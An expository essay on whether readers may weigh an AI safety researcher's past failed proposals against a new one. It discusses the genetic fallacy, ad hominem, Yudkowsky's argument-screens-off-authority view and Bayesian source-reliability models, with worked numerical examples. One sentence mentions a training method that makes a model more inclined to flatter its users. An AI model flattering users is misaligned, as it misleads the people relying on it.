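# Judging AI safety proposals by their authors' past failures: genetic fallacy or evidence of reliability

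## What the genetic fallacy is and what a past record could show

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Researchers and companies keep proposing alignment methods, research plans and policies that would make AI safer. Some of these proposals have failed, and the people behind them have often gone on to propose something else. Some readers trust the next proposal less because the earlier ones failed. Others call that a mistake in reasoning, either the genetic fallacy or an ad hominem. The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. An ad hominem answers an argument by pointing to a fact about the person who makes it. Both terms are older than the dispute about AI, as is most of the philosophical work on when such reasoning goes wrong.

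Suppose a researcher has published five ideas for making AI systems safe, and none of them worked. In the first case, she announces a sixth, saying only "this new method works". In the second case, she publishes the sixth in full, with her reasoning and experimental results. What should a reader infer from the five failures in each case?

In the first case the reader has almost nothing but her word to go on, and the failures bear on how far to trust it, at least if she announced the first five ideas with the same confidence. In the second case the reader can work through the reasoning, and any flaw in it would be there whoever had written it. But the reader still has to trust her on a few things, for instance that she ran the experiments as she describes them and left out no bad results. So the failures seem to matter a good deal in the first case and less in the second, though people disagree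 about how much less.

### The fallacy and its history

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* treats a fallacy as a deceptively bad argument, one that looks better than it is. In the genetic fallacy, "genetic" refers to genesis, the way a belief or theory came about. A handbook chapter, *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), describes the fallacy as advocating a conclusion "based solely on origin". The word "solely" matters because someone who considers the origin along with other evidence has not obviously committed the fallacy.

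Textbooks disagree about whether the genetic fallacy includes favourable judgments. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the philosopher Klement (2002) found that some count any evaluation of a claim by its origin, while others count only attempts to discredit it. One textbook defined the fallacy as an attack on a claim's source, but explained the error in a way that would also rule out praise of the source. In Klement's own example, a politician takes a position on gun control because a study of her constituents showed that she would otherwise lose the election. It would be wrong to infer from this that her position is mistaken. If the position had instead cost her donations, it would be just as wrong to infer that it is correct. Likewise, a reader who thinks that a researcher's five failures cannot count against a sixth safety proposal should not let five successes count in its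 favour, though few people are willing to disregard successes in this way.

In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler, reviewing Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* in *The Nation*, complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", by which he meant replacing logic with psychology. Reference works often credit the name "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. The term originally had a narrower meaning than it does today. According to Klement, it described confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the history of how people arrived at it.

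Four years after Cohen and Nagel, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach introduced the standard terms for that confusion. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, distinguished a thinker's way of finding a theorem from "his way of presenting it before a public", calling the first the context of discovery and the second the context of justification. The usual example is the chemist Kekulé, who claimed to have found the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. The dream belongs to the context of discovery and is not evidence for or against the structure, so chemists still had to test the idea. Later logicians defined the genetic fallacy in Reichenbach's terms. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, cites Wesley Salmon's definition of the fallacy as treating something from the context of discovery as if it belonged to the context of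 justification.

Reichenbach wrote the book in exile from Germany, and Ward passes on a remark by the philosopher Ronald Giere that the distinction was partly meant to deny that a proposer's personal characteristics affect the validity of a hypothesis. Giere especially had in mind being Jewish, at a time when some people spoke of "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. That case makes the genetic fallacy look plainly bad, but it is a poor model for a record of failed proposals. Whether a researcher's earlier methods worked has at least a possible connection with whether the next one will, while a physicist's being Jewish has no connection with whether the physics is right. Klement's list of arguments that really are fallacious includes appeals to class, gender, race, ethical character, political motive and historical circumstance, but not to past errors on the same kind of question.

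Philosophers have never fully agreed on what the distinction is. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach himself drew it more narrowly than most of his readers suppose. On her reading, it separates a psychologist's description of how scientists actually think from a philosopher's description of the argument they present. Judging whether that argument is good was a further task, outside both contexts. She contrasts this with Paul Hoyningen-Huene's simpler modern version, which separates the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether the claim is justified.

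A record of failures doesn't answer the first question, how the researcher found her sixth method, because it concerns five other methods. It helps answer the second question only if such records correlate with later success or failure. Ward reports the strict view that the history of a belief may count in its justification only if someone has separately shown that it is relevant. That seems a fair demand of anyone who cites a record. Whether such records do correlate with later results is an empirical question that logic alone cannot settle.

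### From a bad source to a false claim

Ward illustrates the fallacy with an example about himself. Andy claims that someone is monitoring all his daily activities. A critic replies that Andy is a paranoid schizophrenic and that the claim is a symptom of his illness, and concludes that the claim is false. The argument is not deductively valid, because both premises could be true while people concerned for Andy's welfare really are watching him. Ward thinks it is weak even as an argument about what is probable, since the illness gives others a reason to watch him.

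The critic can make the argument valid by adding the premise that every claim arising mainly from paranoid schizophrenia is false, but that premise is untrue. If the critic changes "every" to "most", nobody can say whether the premise is true without a lot more information.

"Her five earlier methods failed, so this one will fail" has the same gap. The critic must add that authors with five failures always, or usually, fail the sixth time. "Always" is far too strong, and while "usually" might be true, in a field where most ideas fail it might be true of every author, including those with no past failures. The critic needs evidence that authors with past failures do worse than other authors.

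Klement accepts one form of genetic reasoning as sound: if a belief comes from a reliable process, one that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones, then the belief is probably true. A person with good eyesight who sees a cat on a mat in daylight from a few feet away is probably right about the cat. It is harder to argue that a belief is probably false because of its source, since the source must be *anti-reliable*, producing mostly false beliefs, and such sources are rare. Wishful thinking is not anti-reliable, and neither is a magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, because it gets half of them right. Learning that a source is unreliable removes a reason to believe what it produces but does not by itself give a reason to believe the opposite.

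A poor record can therefore leave a reader with no reason to believe the researcher's announcement, but that is not a reason to think it false. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), gives the philosophical tradition's view that the origin of a belief is irrelevant to its truth provided that one has an independent justification for it. This proviso separates the two invented cases, because the reader of the bare announcement has no independent justification.

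### Character, motive and record

The charges of ad hominem and genetic fallacy overlap, and some textbooks classify one as a type of the other. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes the three kinds of ad hominem that textbooks usually distinguish. The abusive kind points to a fault of character or intellect. The circumstantial kind alleges a selfish motive or a dogmatic bias. In the *tu quoque* ("you too"), someone answers a criticism by noting that the critic has done the same thing. Textbooks typically declare all three irrelevant to the merits of a position.

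For failed proposals, a different division is more useful. A critic may attack the researcher's character ("she is arrogant"), her motive ("her employer sells the product") or her competence and record ("her last five methods did not work"). Textbooks don't list the last of these separately but group it with faults of intellect under "abusive", which may be one reason a remark about someone's record so easily sounds like an insult. The dispute about failed safety proposals concerns competence and record. Evidence about character or motive will not settle it, because a researcher with any character or motive could have a good or bad record.

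Some logicians are more lenient than the textbooks. In *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, Woods says an ad hominem serves to raise doubt about whether the other side is making its case in good faith, and he sees no logical mistake in that so long as the conclusion stays presumptive and provisional. Applied to an author's record, his view would allow a reader to approach the sixth proposal warily and read it closely, but not to reject it unread as if the matter were closed.

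### Testimony and argument

*Genetic Fallacy*, an entry on the Fallacy Files, a website about errors in reasoning, distinguishes testimony, which the hearer is asked to believe on the speaker's word, from argument, which offers reasons the hearer can examine. A known liar's testimony deserves little trust, but the fact that an arguer is a liar has no bearing on whether the argument is valid. The entry also separates an argument's premises from its reasoning. The source of a premise can matter, especially when the premise is a claim about past events, but the source of the reasoning cannot, because how strongly the premises support the conclusion depends only on how they are related to it.

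Most proposals contain both testimony and argument. Suppose a researcher writes that she trained a model with her method, that it then gave dangerous answers half as often as before, and that the method therefore makes models safer. The first two statements are testimony to any reader who doesn't repeat the experiment. The inference from them to her conclusion is argument, and anyone can object to it, for example by pointing out that the model may have given fewer answers of any kind. She also testifies by implication, because readers will assume that she didn't run the experiment ten times and report only the best run.

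Safety proposals combine argument and testimony in different proportions. A mathematical proof is nearly all argument, while a company's promise to stop training a model under certain conditions is nearly all testimony, because it concerns what the company will do. The balance also depends on the reader, since a minister or journalist who cannot follow the mathematics has to take even a complete proof on someone's word.

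### Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a compact way to state how much a piece of testimony should move a hearer. The prior probability of a claim is the probability one gives it before considering the new evidence. It is convenient to write it as odds: a probability of one in five is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then reads:

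posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a farmer wants a well in a district where one hole in five strikes water, so the prior odds of water are 1 to 4. A well-digger walks over the field and says "there is water here". This digger says so at 90% of the spots that have water and 10% of the spots that don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. The posterior odds are therefore 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%, so the farmer has good reason to drill.

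A second digger is much worse at telling wet spots from dry ones. He says "there is water here" at 60% of the wet spots and 50% of the dry ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and posterior odds of 1.2 to 4, so his word raises the farmer's probability from 20% to about 23%. The probability would fall below 20% only if a digger said "water" more often at dry spots than at wet ones, as Klement's anti-reliable source does. If he said it at 30% of wet spots and 60% of dry ones, the ratio would be one half and the probability would fall to about 11%.

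A digger's past dry holes are evidence about his likelihood ratio, which is one measure of a source's reliability. A farmer could instead use them to set the starting probability of finding water, by using this digger's own success rate in place of the district's. Doing both carelessly would count the same holes twice. If the farmer has a good geological survey of the field, the digger's history may add little, or nothing if the survey "screens off" the history, as some people think a full argument screens off its author's record.

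The prior matters as much as the ratio. Klement's eight-ball is right half the time because it answers yes-or-no questions, but "this method will keep a very capable AI system safe" is not obviously an even bet before anyone has vouched for it. If such claims are usually false, a reader who gives no weight to an unreliable author's word will still think the method will probably fail. The reader reaches that conclusion because of the low prior, and would reach it even if nobody had made the claim.

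### Alignment proposals and how they fail

A proposal in alignment may be a training method, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It may be a research plan, such as one for scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. Or it may be a policy, such as a rule about when a company should delay a new model. Any of these can be refuted, when someone shows by proof or experiment that it does not do what its authors claimed. Authors can also abandon a proposal that no one has shown to be wrong, because the money ran out or something else looked more promising. And developers can adopt a proposal and get unwanted effects, for example if a training method makes a model more helpful but also more inclined to flatter its users. Only refutation shows directly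 that the authors said something false, and an adopted method with bad side effects may be a success by its authors' own measure. The five failures in the invented pair could be any mixture of these, so a reader who knows only the number of failures knows little about the researcher.

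## The view that only the argument should count

On one view, a researcher's five failed proposals stop mattering once a reader has her sixth in full and can follow its reasoning. The reader should then judge the proposal without considering who wrote it. The best-known defence of this view is *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher. The essay is about authority in general and doesn't discuss AI or failed proposals.

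### Four speakers

Yudkowsky imagines that Arthur hears surprising claims from four people. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Each makes a claim about rocks without giving an argument, and Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie make claims about physics, and both insist that they have given the best explanation they can. David explains his reasoning in detail and gives references, while Ernie's argument contains several leaps of faith. Arthur thinks David's claim is 90% likely to be true and Ernie's 10%.

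Authority and argument stop seeming equivalent when Arthur asks each pair for the information he is missing. Barry and Charles both give full technical cases, which are equally good, and their references check out. David and Ernie have about the same credentials, whether strong or weak. Yudkowsky thinks Arthur should still find David much more credible than Ernie, but Barry at most slightly more credible than Charles. A listener who knows the whole argument can learn little more from the speaker's authority, though one who knows only the authority still wants to hear the argument.

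Charles's arrests have nothing to do with rocks, so they are easier to set aside than the record of a researcher whose safety methods keep failing. But Barry loses his advantage because Arthur can check both arguments himself, and Barry would lose it even if Charles had a long history of being wrong about rocks.

### Screening off

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a sprinkler. It runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night. Night matters only because it makes the sprinkler more likely to be on, so once you know whether the sprinkler is on, knowing the time of day doesn't help you predict whether the pavement is slippery.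 In probability terms, the sprinkler *screens off* the night from the pavement.

The notion of screening off comes from Reichenbach, the philosopher who separated discovery from justification. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, illustrates Reichenbach's two conditions with a detective. A suspect's fingerprints at the scene must be evidence of guilt when taken alone, and they must stop being evidence once the detective knows that the suspect was there during the crime. Both conditions hold, because the fingerprints point to guilt only by showing that the suspect was present. So someone can think that a full argument screens off its author's record without denying that the record is evidence. This view is more careful than a simple charge of genetic fallacy, since it allows the five failures to count against a proposal announced without an argument.

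Yudkowsky draws authority and argument as a chain in which truth leads to good arguments and good arguments lead to expert belief. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept it. A listener who learns that an expert believes something can reason backwards, from the belief to the probable existence of good arguments and from there to the probable truth of the claim. A listener who already has the arguments can skip the first of those inferences. For a safety proposal, the result is:

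P(works | argument, author) = P(works | argument)

The left side of the equation is the probability that the method works, given the argument and everything the reader knows about its author, and the right side is the probability given the argument alone. If the two are equal, a reader who has checked the argument should be as confident after learning of five failures as after learning of five successes. The record was evidence of how reliable the author's belief was, and she no longer relies on that belief. Both probabilities may still be low, because a complete argument can be weak.

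### The Wright brothers and Ezekiel Bulver

In a companion essay, *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky advises people to look for evidence as close as possible to the question they are asking. In his example, the Wright brothers say that their plane will fly, and the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin doubts it. People judging by reputation will side with Kelvin over two bicycle mechanics, but those who can follow both sides' calculations have much less use for reputations. Yudkowsky suspects that Kelvin had no calculations, only incredulity. Someone who watches the plane fly can do without most of the calculations too. The nearest equivalent for an alignment method is to train a model with it and see how the model behaves, although a test on today's models is only indirect evidence about much more capable ones.

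C. S. Lewis, the novelist and critic, made a related complaint in the 1940s. He thought people had fallen into the habit of assuming an opponent was wrong and going straight on to explain how he came to be so silly. He called this "Bulverism", after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his mother dismiss his father's point about triangles with "you say that because you are a man". Lewis gave the example of calculating that he had a large bank balance. Others could find out whether this was wishful thinking only by checking his arithmetic, not by studying his psychology. If the arithmetic was wrong, it might then be worth asking why.

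A critic who says that a researcher is too much in love with her theory to see its faults, without having found a fault in her sixth proposal, is a Bulverist. Saying only that her five failures make a sixth more likely is not Bulverism, because it neither assumes that the proposal is wrong nor tries to explain her error. Lewis also worried that each side could use such attacks equally well against the other. That is true of motives, which anyone can allege about anyone, but less true of records, because some people's proposals have worked better than others'. Anybody who can add can check the claim in Lewis's example, but a client who never sees the books has good reason to ask how often the accountant has been wrong.

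### What the equation needs

The equation is safe only if the argument contains everything relevant that a reader could learn from the author's belief. An argument can leave some of this out in several ways.

An author's authority can still count as evidence when the author has not stated the argument in full. Yudkowsky stipulates that Ernie's case includes every inferential step Ernie took and every authority he listened to. In the comments on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely give full technical cases to audiences able to understand them, and that they often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people tend to give authority too much credence even where they can partly evaluate the arguments, so relying more on argument is still a good rule of thumb. Another commenter pointed out that mathematicians can be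 quite sure of a result long before they can sketch a proof, because they have done so much similar mathematics. Their confidence therefore reflects information that is not in any written argument.

The reader must also be able to judge each step. Otherwise, in Yudkowsky's words, technical arguments are "just impressive noises". One commenter imagined a high-school student who checks every line of a proof and finds no problem, and a mathematician who glances at it and calls it invalid. Most people would believe the mathematician, since a single flaw can ruin a proof and a partial check may miss it. A commenter writing seventeen years after the essay thought that popular cranks depend on audiences who wrongly believe they can follow all the technical arguments. If so, Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is bad advice for many people. Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes refusing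 to be moved by clever arguments for eccentric theories of ancient history. If a false argument would convince him as easily as a true one, then his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 under Bayes' rule and is no evidence that the argument is true.

Competent readers make slips too. In *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?*, Lasonen-Aarnio quotes an example from the philosopher David Christensen, who does a calculation in his head and gets 43. If a reliable friend gets 45, Christensen should become less confident, even though both of them worked from the same figures. Lasonen-Aarnio notes that few philosophers have recently held that having the same evidence as someone always makes their opinion of it irrelevant. She compares this to someone with rusty French who hears every word a Frenchwoman says but is still wise to ask other listeners what she said. This seems right,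 so other people's opinions can remain useful to a reader who has the whole argument. It gives less support for considering the author's record, because a reader who fears having made a slip can ask any competent person, and the author would be an odd one to choose.

An author may also leave out evidence. One commenter compared a typical argument to one term from a very long sum. A reader who knows that the term is positive can infer little about the total, especially if nobody knows how the speaker chose it. Yudkowsky himself named global warming as a question on which people should not follow his advice. So many observations bear on it that trying to check them all will work even worse than trying to decide which authority to trust.

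Leaving things out does more damage when the author does it to persuade. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He can't legally say anything false, but he doesn't have to tell everything he knows. He can truthfully say that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one, while leaving out any evidence that the box has no diamond.

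An example in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* quantifies how much this matters. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If he chose those three flips before seeing any results, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the odds become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If instead he reports every head and omits every tail, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. A listener who can confirm that every word of the report is true still cannot interpret it without knowing how the flipper chose what to report.

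A bad record is most likely to become relevant again at this point. Yudkowsky's essay mentions two dice, which are independent until you learn their total. If the total is 7 and the first die shows 6, the second must show 1. Similarly, a paper may be convincing because the method works or because the author is good at making methods look as though they work. Suppose a reader finds the paper convincing, and then learns that the same author wrote five equally convincing papers about methods that failed. She should now attribute more of the paper's persuasiveness to the author's skill. This worry doesn't apply to a complete proof that she can check line by line, because skill at persuasion cannot make an invalid step valid.

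### What Yudkowsky concedes

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky writes, "In practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority." One reason is that a good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence an authority considered doesn't reveal what they missed. The other is that few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, so judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that a reader can't copy without the authority's thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist and leading writer on the subject, than to the same statement from himself, because Jaynes's extra fifty years of experience "should not count for literally zero influence".

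He adds that this advantage holds only when other things are equal, and that better arguments easily outweigh it. He found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

The concession also counts against lesser authorities. Yudkowsky says their arguments are less reliable because they are less likely to know of the counterevidence. By his reasoning, if a researcher's five methods failed because she overlooked problems that others knew about, readers have some reason to suspect that she has overlooked another. He thinks the effect is slight, which is plausible for Jaynes and algebra, but it may not be slight where the argument has large gaps. The essay therefore defends the claim that a competent reader who has the full argument should give the author very little weight, which is weaker than the view that *only* the argument should count.

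### Could authority screen off argument instead?

One commenter said the essay assumed its conclusion, and thought one could rearrange some of its words to argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence. Another replied that evidence must come earlier in the chain, because it often changes what experts believe, while their beliefs never change the evidence.

Invented figures show why the order matters. Suppose that one method in five works, that 90% of working methods and 10% of non-working ones have good arguments, and that an expert endorses 80% of the methods with good arguments and 20% of those without. A reader who learns only that the expert endorses a method should raise her probability that it works from 20% to about 42%. If she then reads the argument, she should go up to 69% if it is good and down to about 3% if it is bad. If she instead reads a good argument first,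 she should go straight to 69% and stay there whether or not the expert endorses the method. In this model, the expert's opinion would make the argument redundant only if the expert sorted good arguments from bad ones without error.

Someone can also pick a conclusion first and look for reasons afterwards. Yudkowsky discusses this in *The Bottom Line*, using the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the signs on the boxes before writing down an estimate, so her estimate depends on the signs. A clever arguer writes for whichever owner pays him more, so his conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. But anyone can see the blue stamp he points to, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, and it is evidence whatever he believes.

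Weatherson argues against a philosophical principle related to the commenter's reversal, that once a rational person has judged the evidence, her judgment screens off the evidence itself. When two equally capable people disagree, their judgments may cancel out, but without this principle the evidence they started from can still favour one side. His argument is about a person's own judgments, so it supports Yudkowsky only indirectly, but it suggests that a reader who has good evidence should not let anyone's verdict replace it.

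The asymmetry therefore holds for a reader who can assess the argument. It is more or less reversed for the student with the proof, because once the mathematician has called the proof invalid, the student's impression that every line looked fine is very weak evidence that it is valid. Another commenter traced the problem to Yudkowsky's use of "argument goodness" for both the reasons that convinced the expert and the version the expert passes on, which the listener can assess only imperfectly. The equation fits the expert's full reasons much better than it fits what a listener usually has.

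### Reading a proposal on this view

On this view, someone evaluating a new alignment proposal by an author with a bad record should read the proposal before looking up the author, and try to find the step that fails. The record can help with this. If the author's five earlier methods all relied on human raters to notice mistakes that the raters could not notice, the reader can check whether the sixth does too.

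If a step depends on results the reader can't see, she should ask for them, including the runs that went badly, or test the method herself. If she can't follow the mathematics, she should admit it and consult someone who can and has no stake in the answer. When none of this is possible, she has only testimony to rely on, and the equation gives her no reason to ignore the record. How often real safety proposals leave readers in that position is a separate question.

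The equation also doesn't help anyone decide what to read. A funder with fifty proposals and time to read five does not yet have any arguments to judge. She can reasonably use the authors' records to choose the five, as long as she doesn't then treat the other forty-five as refuted.

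## The view that an author's record is evidence

A funder who uses authors' records to pick five proposals out of fifty is treating past results as evidence. Some people think she should still give those records at least some weight after reading the five, because past failures are evidence of how often an author is right. Most of the philosophy and psychology behind this view is not about AI, but it explains fairly exactly how much a bad record can show about a new proposal.

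### Explaining why someone believes something

Klement accepts that a belief from a reliable process is probably true, and he also defends a less direct kind of reasoning from origins. Often nobody knows how a belief arose, so people look for the best explanation of it. In his example, someone asks him where the 2004 Summer Olympics will be. He is sure the answer is Athens but can't remember how he learned it. He knows he rarely forms such beliefs at random, so he probably got this one from a newspaper or another reliable source, and it is probably true.

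A reader who takes a researcher's word for a new method reasons in much the same way. The best explanation for the researcher's confidence seems to be that she tested the method and it worked. But if she announced five earlier methods just as confidently and they failed, another explanation is that she becomes confident in her methods whether or not they work. Klement thinks a critic may legitimately reply like this, even though the reply can look like a textbook genetic fallacy. The original argument relied on a claim about where the belief came from, so the critic may dispute that claim.

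Klement applies the same reasoning to arguments. Suppose he has just finished an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether it is right. He might reassure himself that he has usually been right when he accepted a proof after close examination. If someone then points out that he wrote this one under great stress, or under pressure to publish, he should be less confident that he would have noticed a mistake, even though neither affects whether the finished proof is valid. A reader who can't follow the proof is in a similar position, but has to rely on Klement's accuracy instead of her own.

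Further information can overturn such inferences. Klement describes a man in a business suit walking into a convenience store. He is probably going to buy something, but not if he is also wearing a ski mask and brandishing a pistol. Likewise, five failures may make a sixth more likely, but they matter much less if another laboratory has already repeated the new experiment successfully.

### Success rates and prior probabilities

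Klement's examples concern the reliability of a person's beliefs. Wesley Salmon, whose definition of the genetic fallacy appeared earlier, was more interested in the hypotheses themselves. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, he argued that scientists need some prior probability for a hypothesis before they consider an experiment's result. He thought these priors ultimately refer to how often various kinds of hypotheses have succeeded, so a scientist should ask whether a new hypothesis is of a type likely to succeed.

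The more popular alternative treats a prior as a scientist's personal degree of conviction. Salmon found this frightening in its pure form, since it would let a scientist give a hypothesis a very low prior because he had a hangover or disliked the politics or ethnic group of whoever first proposed it. Salmon wanted scientists to ignore such things and use all their relevant experience. By his test, an author's record is relevant if methods from authors with similar records succeed less often.

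Salmon admitted that working out priors as frequencies is enormously difficult. For a safety proposal, one difficulty is deciding what kind of hypothesis it is. The sixth method belongs with this researcher's other methods, but it may also belong with methods that rely on human raters, or with methods tested only on small models. These groups could have very different success rates.

The record also has to be a rate, not just a count of failures. Salmon's illustration of Bayes' theorem, which he used for another purpose, shows why. A factory has a new machine that makes 5,000 can openers a day, of which 1% are defective, and an old machine that makes 1,000 a day, of which 3% are defective. An opener from the old machine is three times as likely to be defective, so its origin is good evidence about its quality before anyone has tried it. But the new machine makes 50 defective openers a day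 and the old one only 30, so a defective opener picked at random has a 5/8 probability of coming from the new machine, even though that machine is more reliable. In the same way, a researcher who proposes many methods can have more failures than a less reliable colleague who proposes few.

### A formula for source reliability

The farmer in the earlier example knew how often each well-digger was right. Readers of safety proposals rarely know this about an author, so it helps to include reliability explicitly in the calculation. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) describes a model in which a source's report depends on both whether a claim is true and whether the source is reliable. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had studied such models in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

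In a simple version, the source tracks the truth with probability *r*, which means endorsing the claim if it is true and not endorsing it if it is false. Otherwise, the source endorses the claim with probability *a*, regardless of whether it is true. A true claim can get an endorsement in either way, so the probability of an endorsement is r + (1 − r)a. A false claim can get one only when the source isn't tracking the truth, which has probability (1 − r)a. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is therefore:

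(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

Suppose that one alignment method in ten works, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and that *a* is 0.5. If a researcher's *r* is 0.6, her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and raises the probability that her method works from 10% to about 31%. If *r* is 0.2, the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the probability rises only to about 14%. If *r* is 0, she is equally likely to endorse a method whether or not it works, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

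A worthless endorsement returns the reader to the prior and does not make the proposal false. In this model the ratio can never be less than 1, because the top of the fraction is the bottom plus *r*. A reader who gave the researcher's method a 31% chance because they trusted her should return to the prior of 10% on learning that her word is worthless. Her endorsement alone would justify going lower only if the reader thought her anti-reliable in Klement's sense.

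Weak praise is a partial exception. Hahn and colleagues describe a university applicant, James, whose reference letter says only that he is punctual and polite. The letter can lower a reader's opinion of James, because a referee who knew him well would have mentioned any greater strengths. An author usually knows her own method very well, so if she reports only that it is cheap and easy to use, a reader may reasonably suspect that it did badly on the tests that matter.

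The value of *a* also makes a large difference. Suppose *r* is 0.6 but the researcher endorses every method she considers when she isn't tracking the truth, so *a* is 1. The ratio falls to 2.5, and her endorsement raises a reader's credence from 10% to only about 22%. If *a* were 0.1, the ratio would be 16 and the reader's credence would rise to 64%. An author's endorsements are therefore less informative if she is enthusiastic about all her ideas.

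Unreliability also limits how much a reader can learn from the results an author reports. Suppose a researcher reports an experiment that would settle whether a method works, if it happened as she says. With *r* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, her report can raise a reader's confidence in the method from 50% to 80% at most, because she might have reported the same result for a method that doesn't work. Hahn and colleagues call this "levelling out". The limit doesn't apply to a proof that the reader can check.

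### What five failures show about reliability

Readers have to estimate *r* partly from the author's record. Suppose a reader has heard all six of the researcher's announcements, doesn't yet know how the first five methods turned out, and thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0. With the other figures unchanged, she should give the sixth method about a 20% chance, halfway between 31% and 10%.

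The reader then learns that the first five methods failed. If *r* is 0.6, each had about a 69% chance of failing, and the chance that all five would fail was 16%. If *r* is 0, each had a 90% chance of failing, and the chance that all five would fail was 59%. The failures are therefore about 3.7 times as probable if the researcher's word is worthless. The reader should now put the chance that it is worthless at about 79%, and her probability that the sixth method works should fall from 20% to about 14%.

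This is a fairly small change for five failures in a row, because most methods in the example fail, including most that a fairly good source endorses. If half of all methods worked, five failures would be nearly 100 times as likely from the worthless source as from the good one. A critic who cites a researcher's failures therefore needs some idea of how often anyone succeeds at the same kind of problem.

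The calculation assumes that the five results are independent once *r* is known. If all five methods depended on the same mistaken assumption, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence about the author's judgment than to five.

### Two ways a record can matter

Besides reducing trust in an author's word, a poor record can suggest that her ideas seldom succeed, which lowers the prior probability of the method, as in Salmon's approach. A reader's estimate can then fall below the field's base rate of 10%, which is as low as discounting her word alone could take it.

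The researcher's record still matters after the reader has found a good argument for the method and no longer relies on the researcher's word at all. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a good argument has a likelihood ratio of 9. A reader who gives the method a 10% chance of working should raise that to 50% after finding one. If only 2% of this researcher's methods work, the same argument should raise the reader's estimate to only about 16%.

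This conflicts with Yudkowsky's equation, in which the author makes no difference once the reader has the argument. In his equation, the expert's belief depends on the argument, whereas an author's skill affects which methods she thinks of and so whether they work. A good argument therefore doesn't make her skill irrelevant unless the argument is nearly conclusive or the reader can tell whether the new method shares the weaknesses of the old ones. If the five methods failed because raters missed mistakes, and the sixth doesn't use raters, the reader has much less reason to start at 2%.

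However, a success rate as low as 2% is hard to establish. An author with a 2% success rate would fail with all five methods about 90% of the time, and an author with a 10% rate would do so 59% of the time. Five failures are only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower rate, so they hardly distinguish a poor author from a typical one. A critic would need a longer record, an explanation of why the methods failed, or data on how well people with past failures do in later work.

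A reader also has to avoid counting the failures twice, as with the well-digger's dry holes. If 2% is the success rate of methods the researcher has publicly endorsed, it already accounts for her endorsement.

### Experiments on content and source

Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people combine a message's content with its source's reliability in roughly this way. Their model predicts that the two interact, so a more reliable source should affect belief in some messages more than in others.

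In the first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues on four topics. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a new drug is safe because he has read that experiments found no side effects. Dave had read about either one experiment or fifty, either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address that suggested spam. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10. They gave higher ratings when the source was better and when there was more evidence. Ratings were particularly high when a good source was combined with strong evidence, as the model predicted.

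The second experiment measured people's own beliefs. The researchers asked 120 undergraduates at Cardiff University how strongly they believed that an energy drink called Fizz would increase their energy levels, both before and after reading a message about it. The message came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email. One version cited statistics and scientific tests, another quoted praise from athletes, and the weakest was mainly about the drink's bubbles and name. Source and content interacted again, but this time the watchdog changed beliefs significantly more than the email only when the message quoted praise from athletes.

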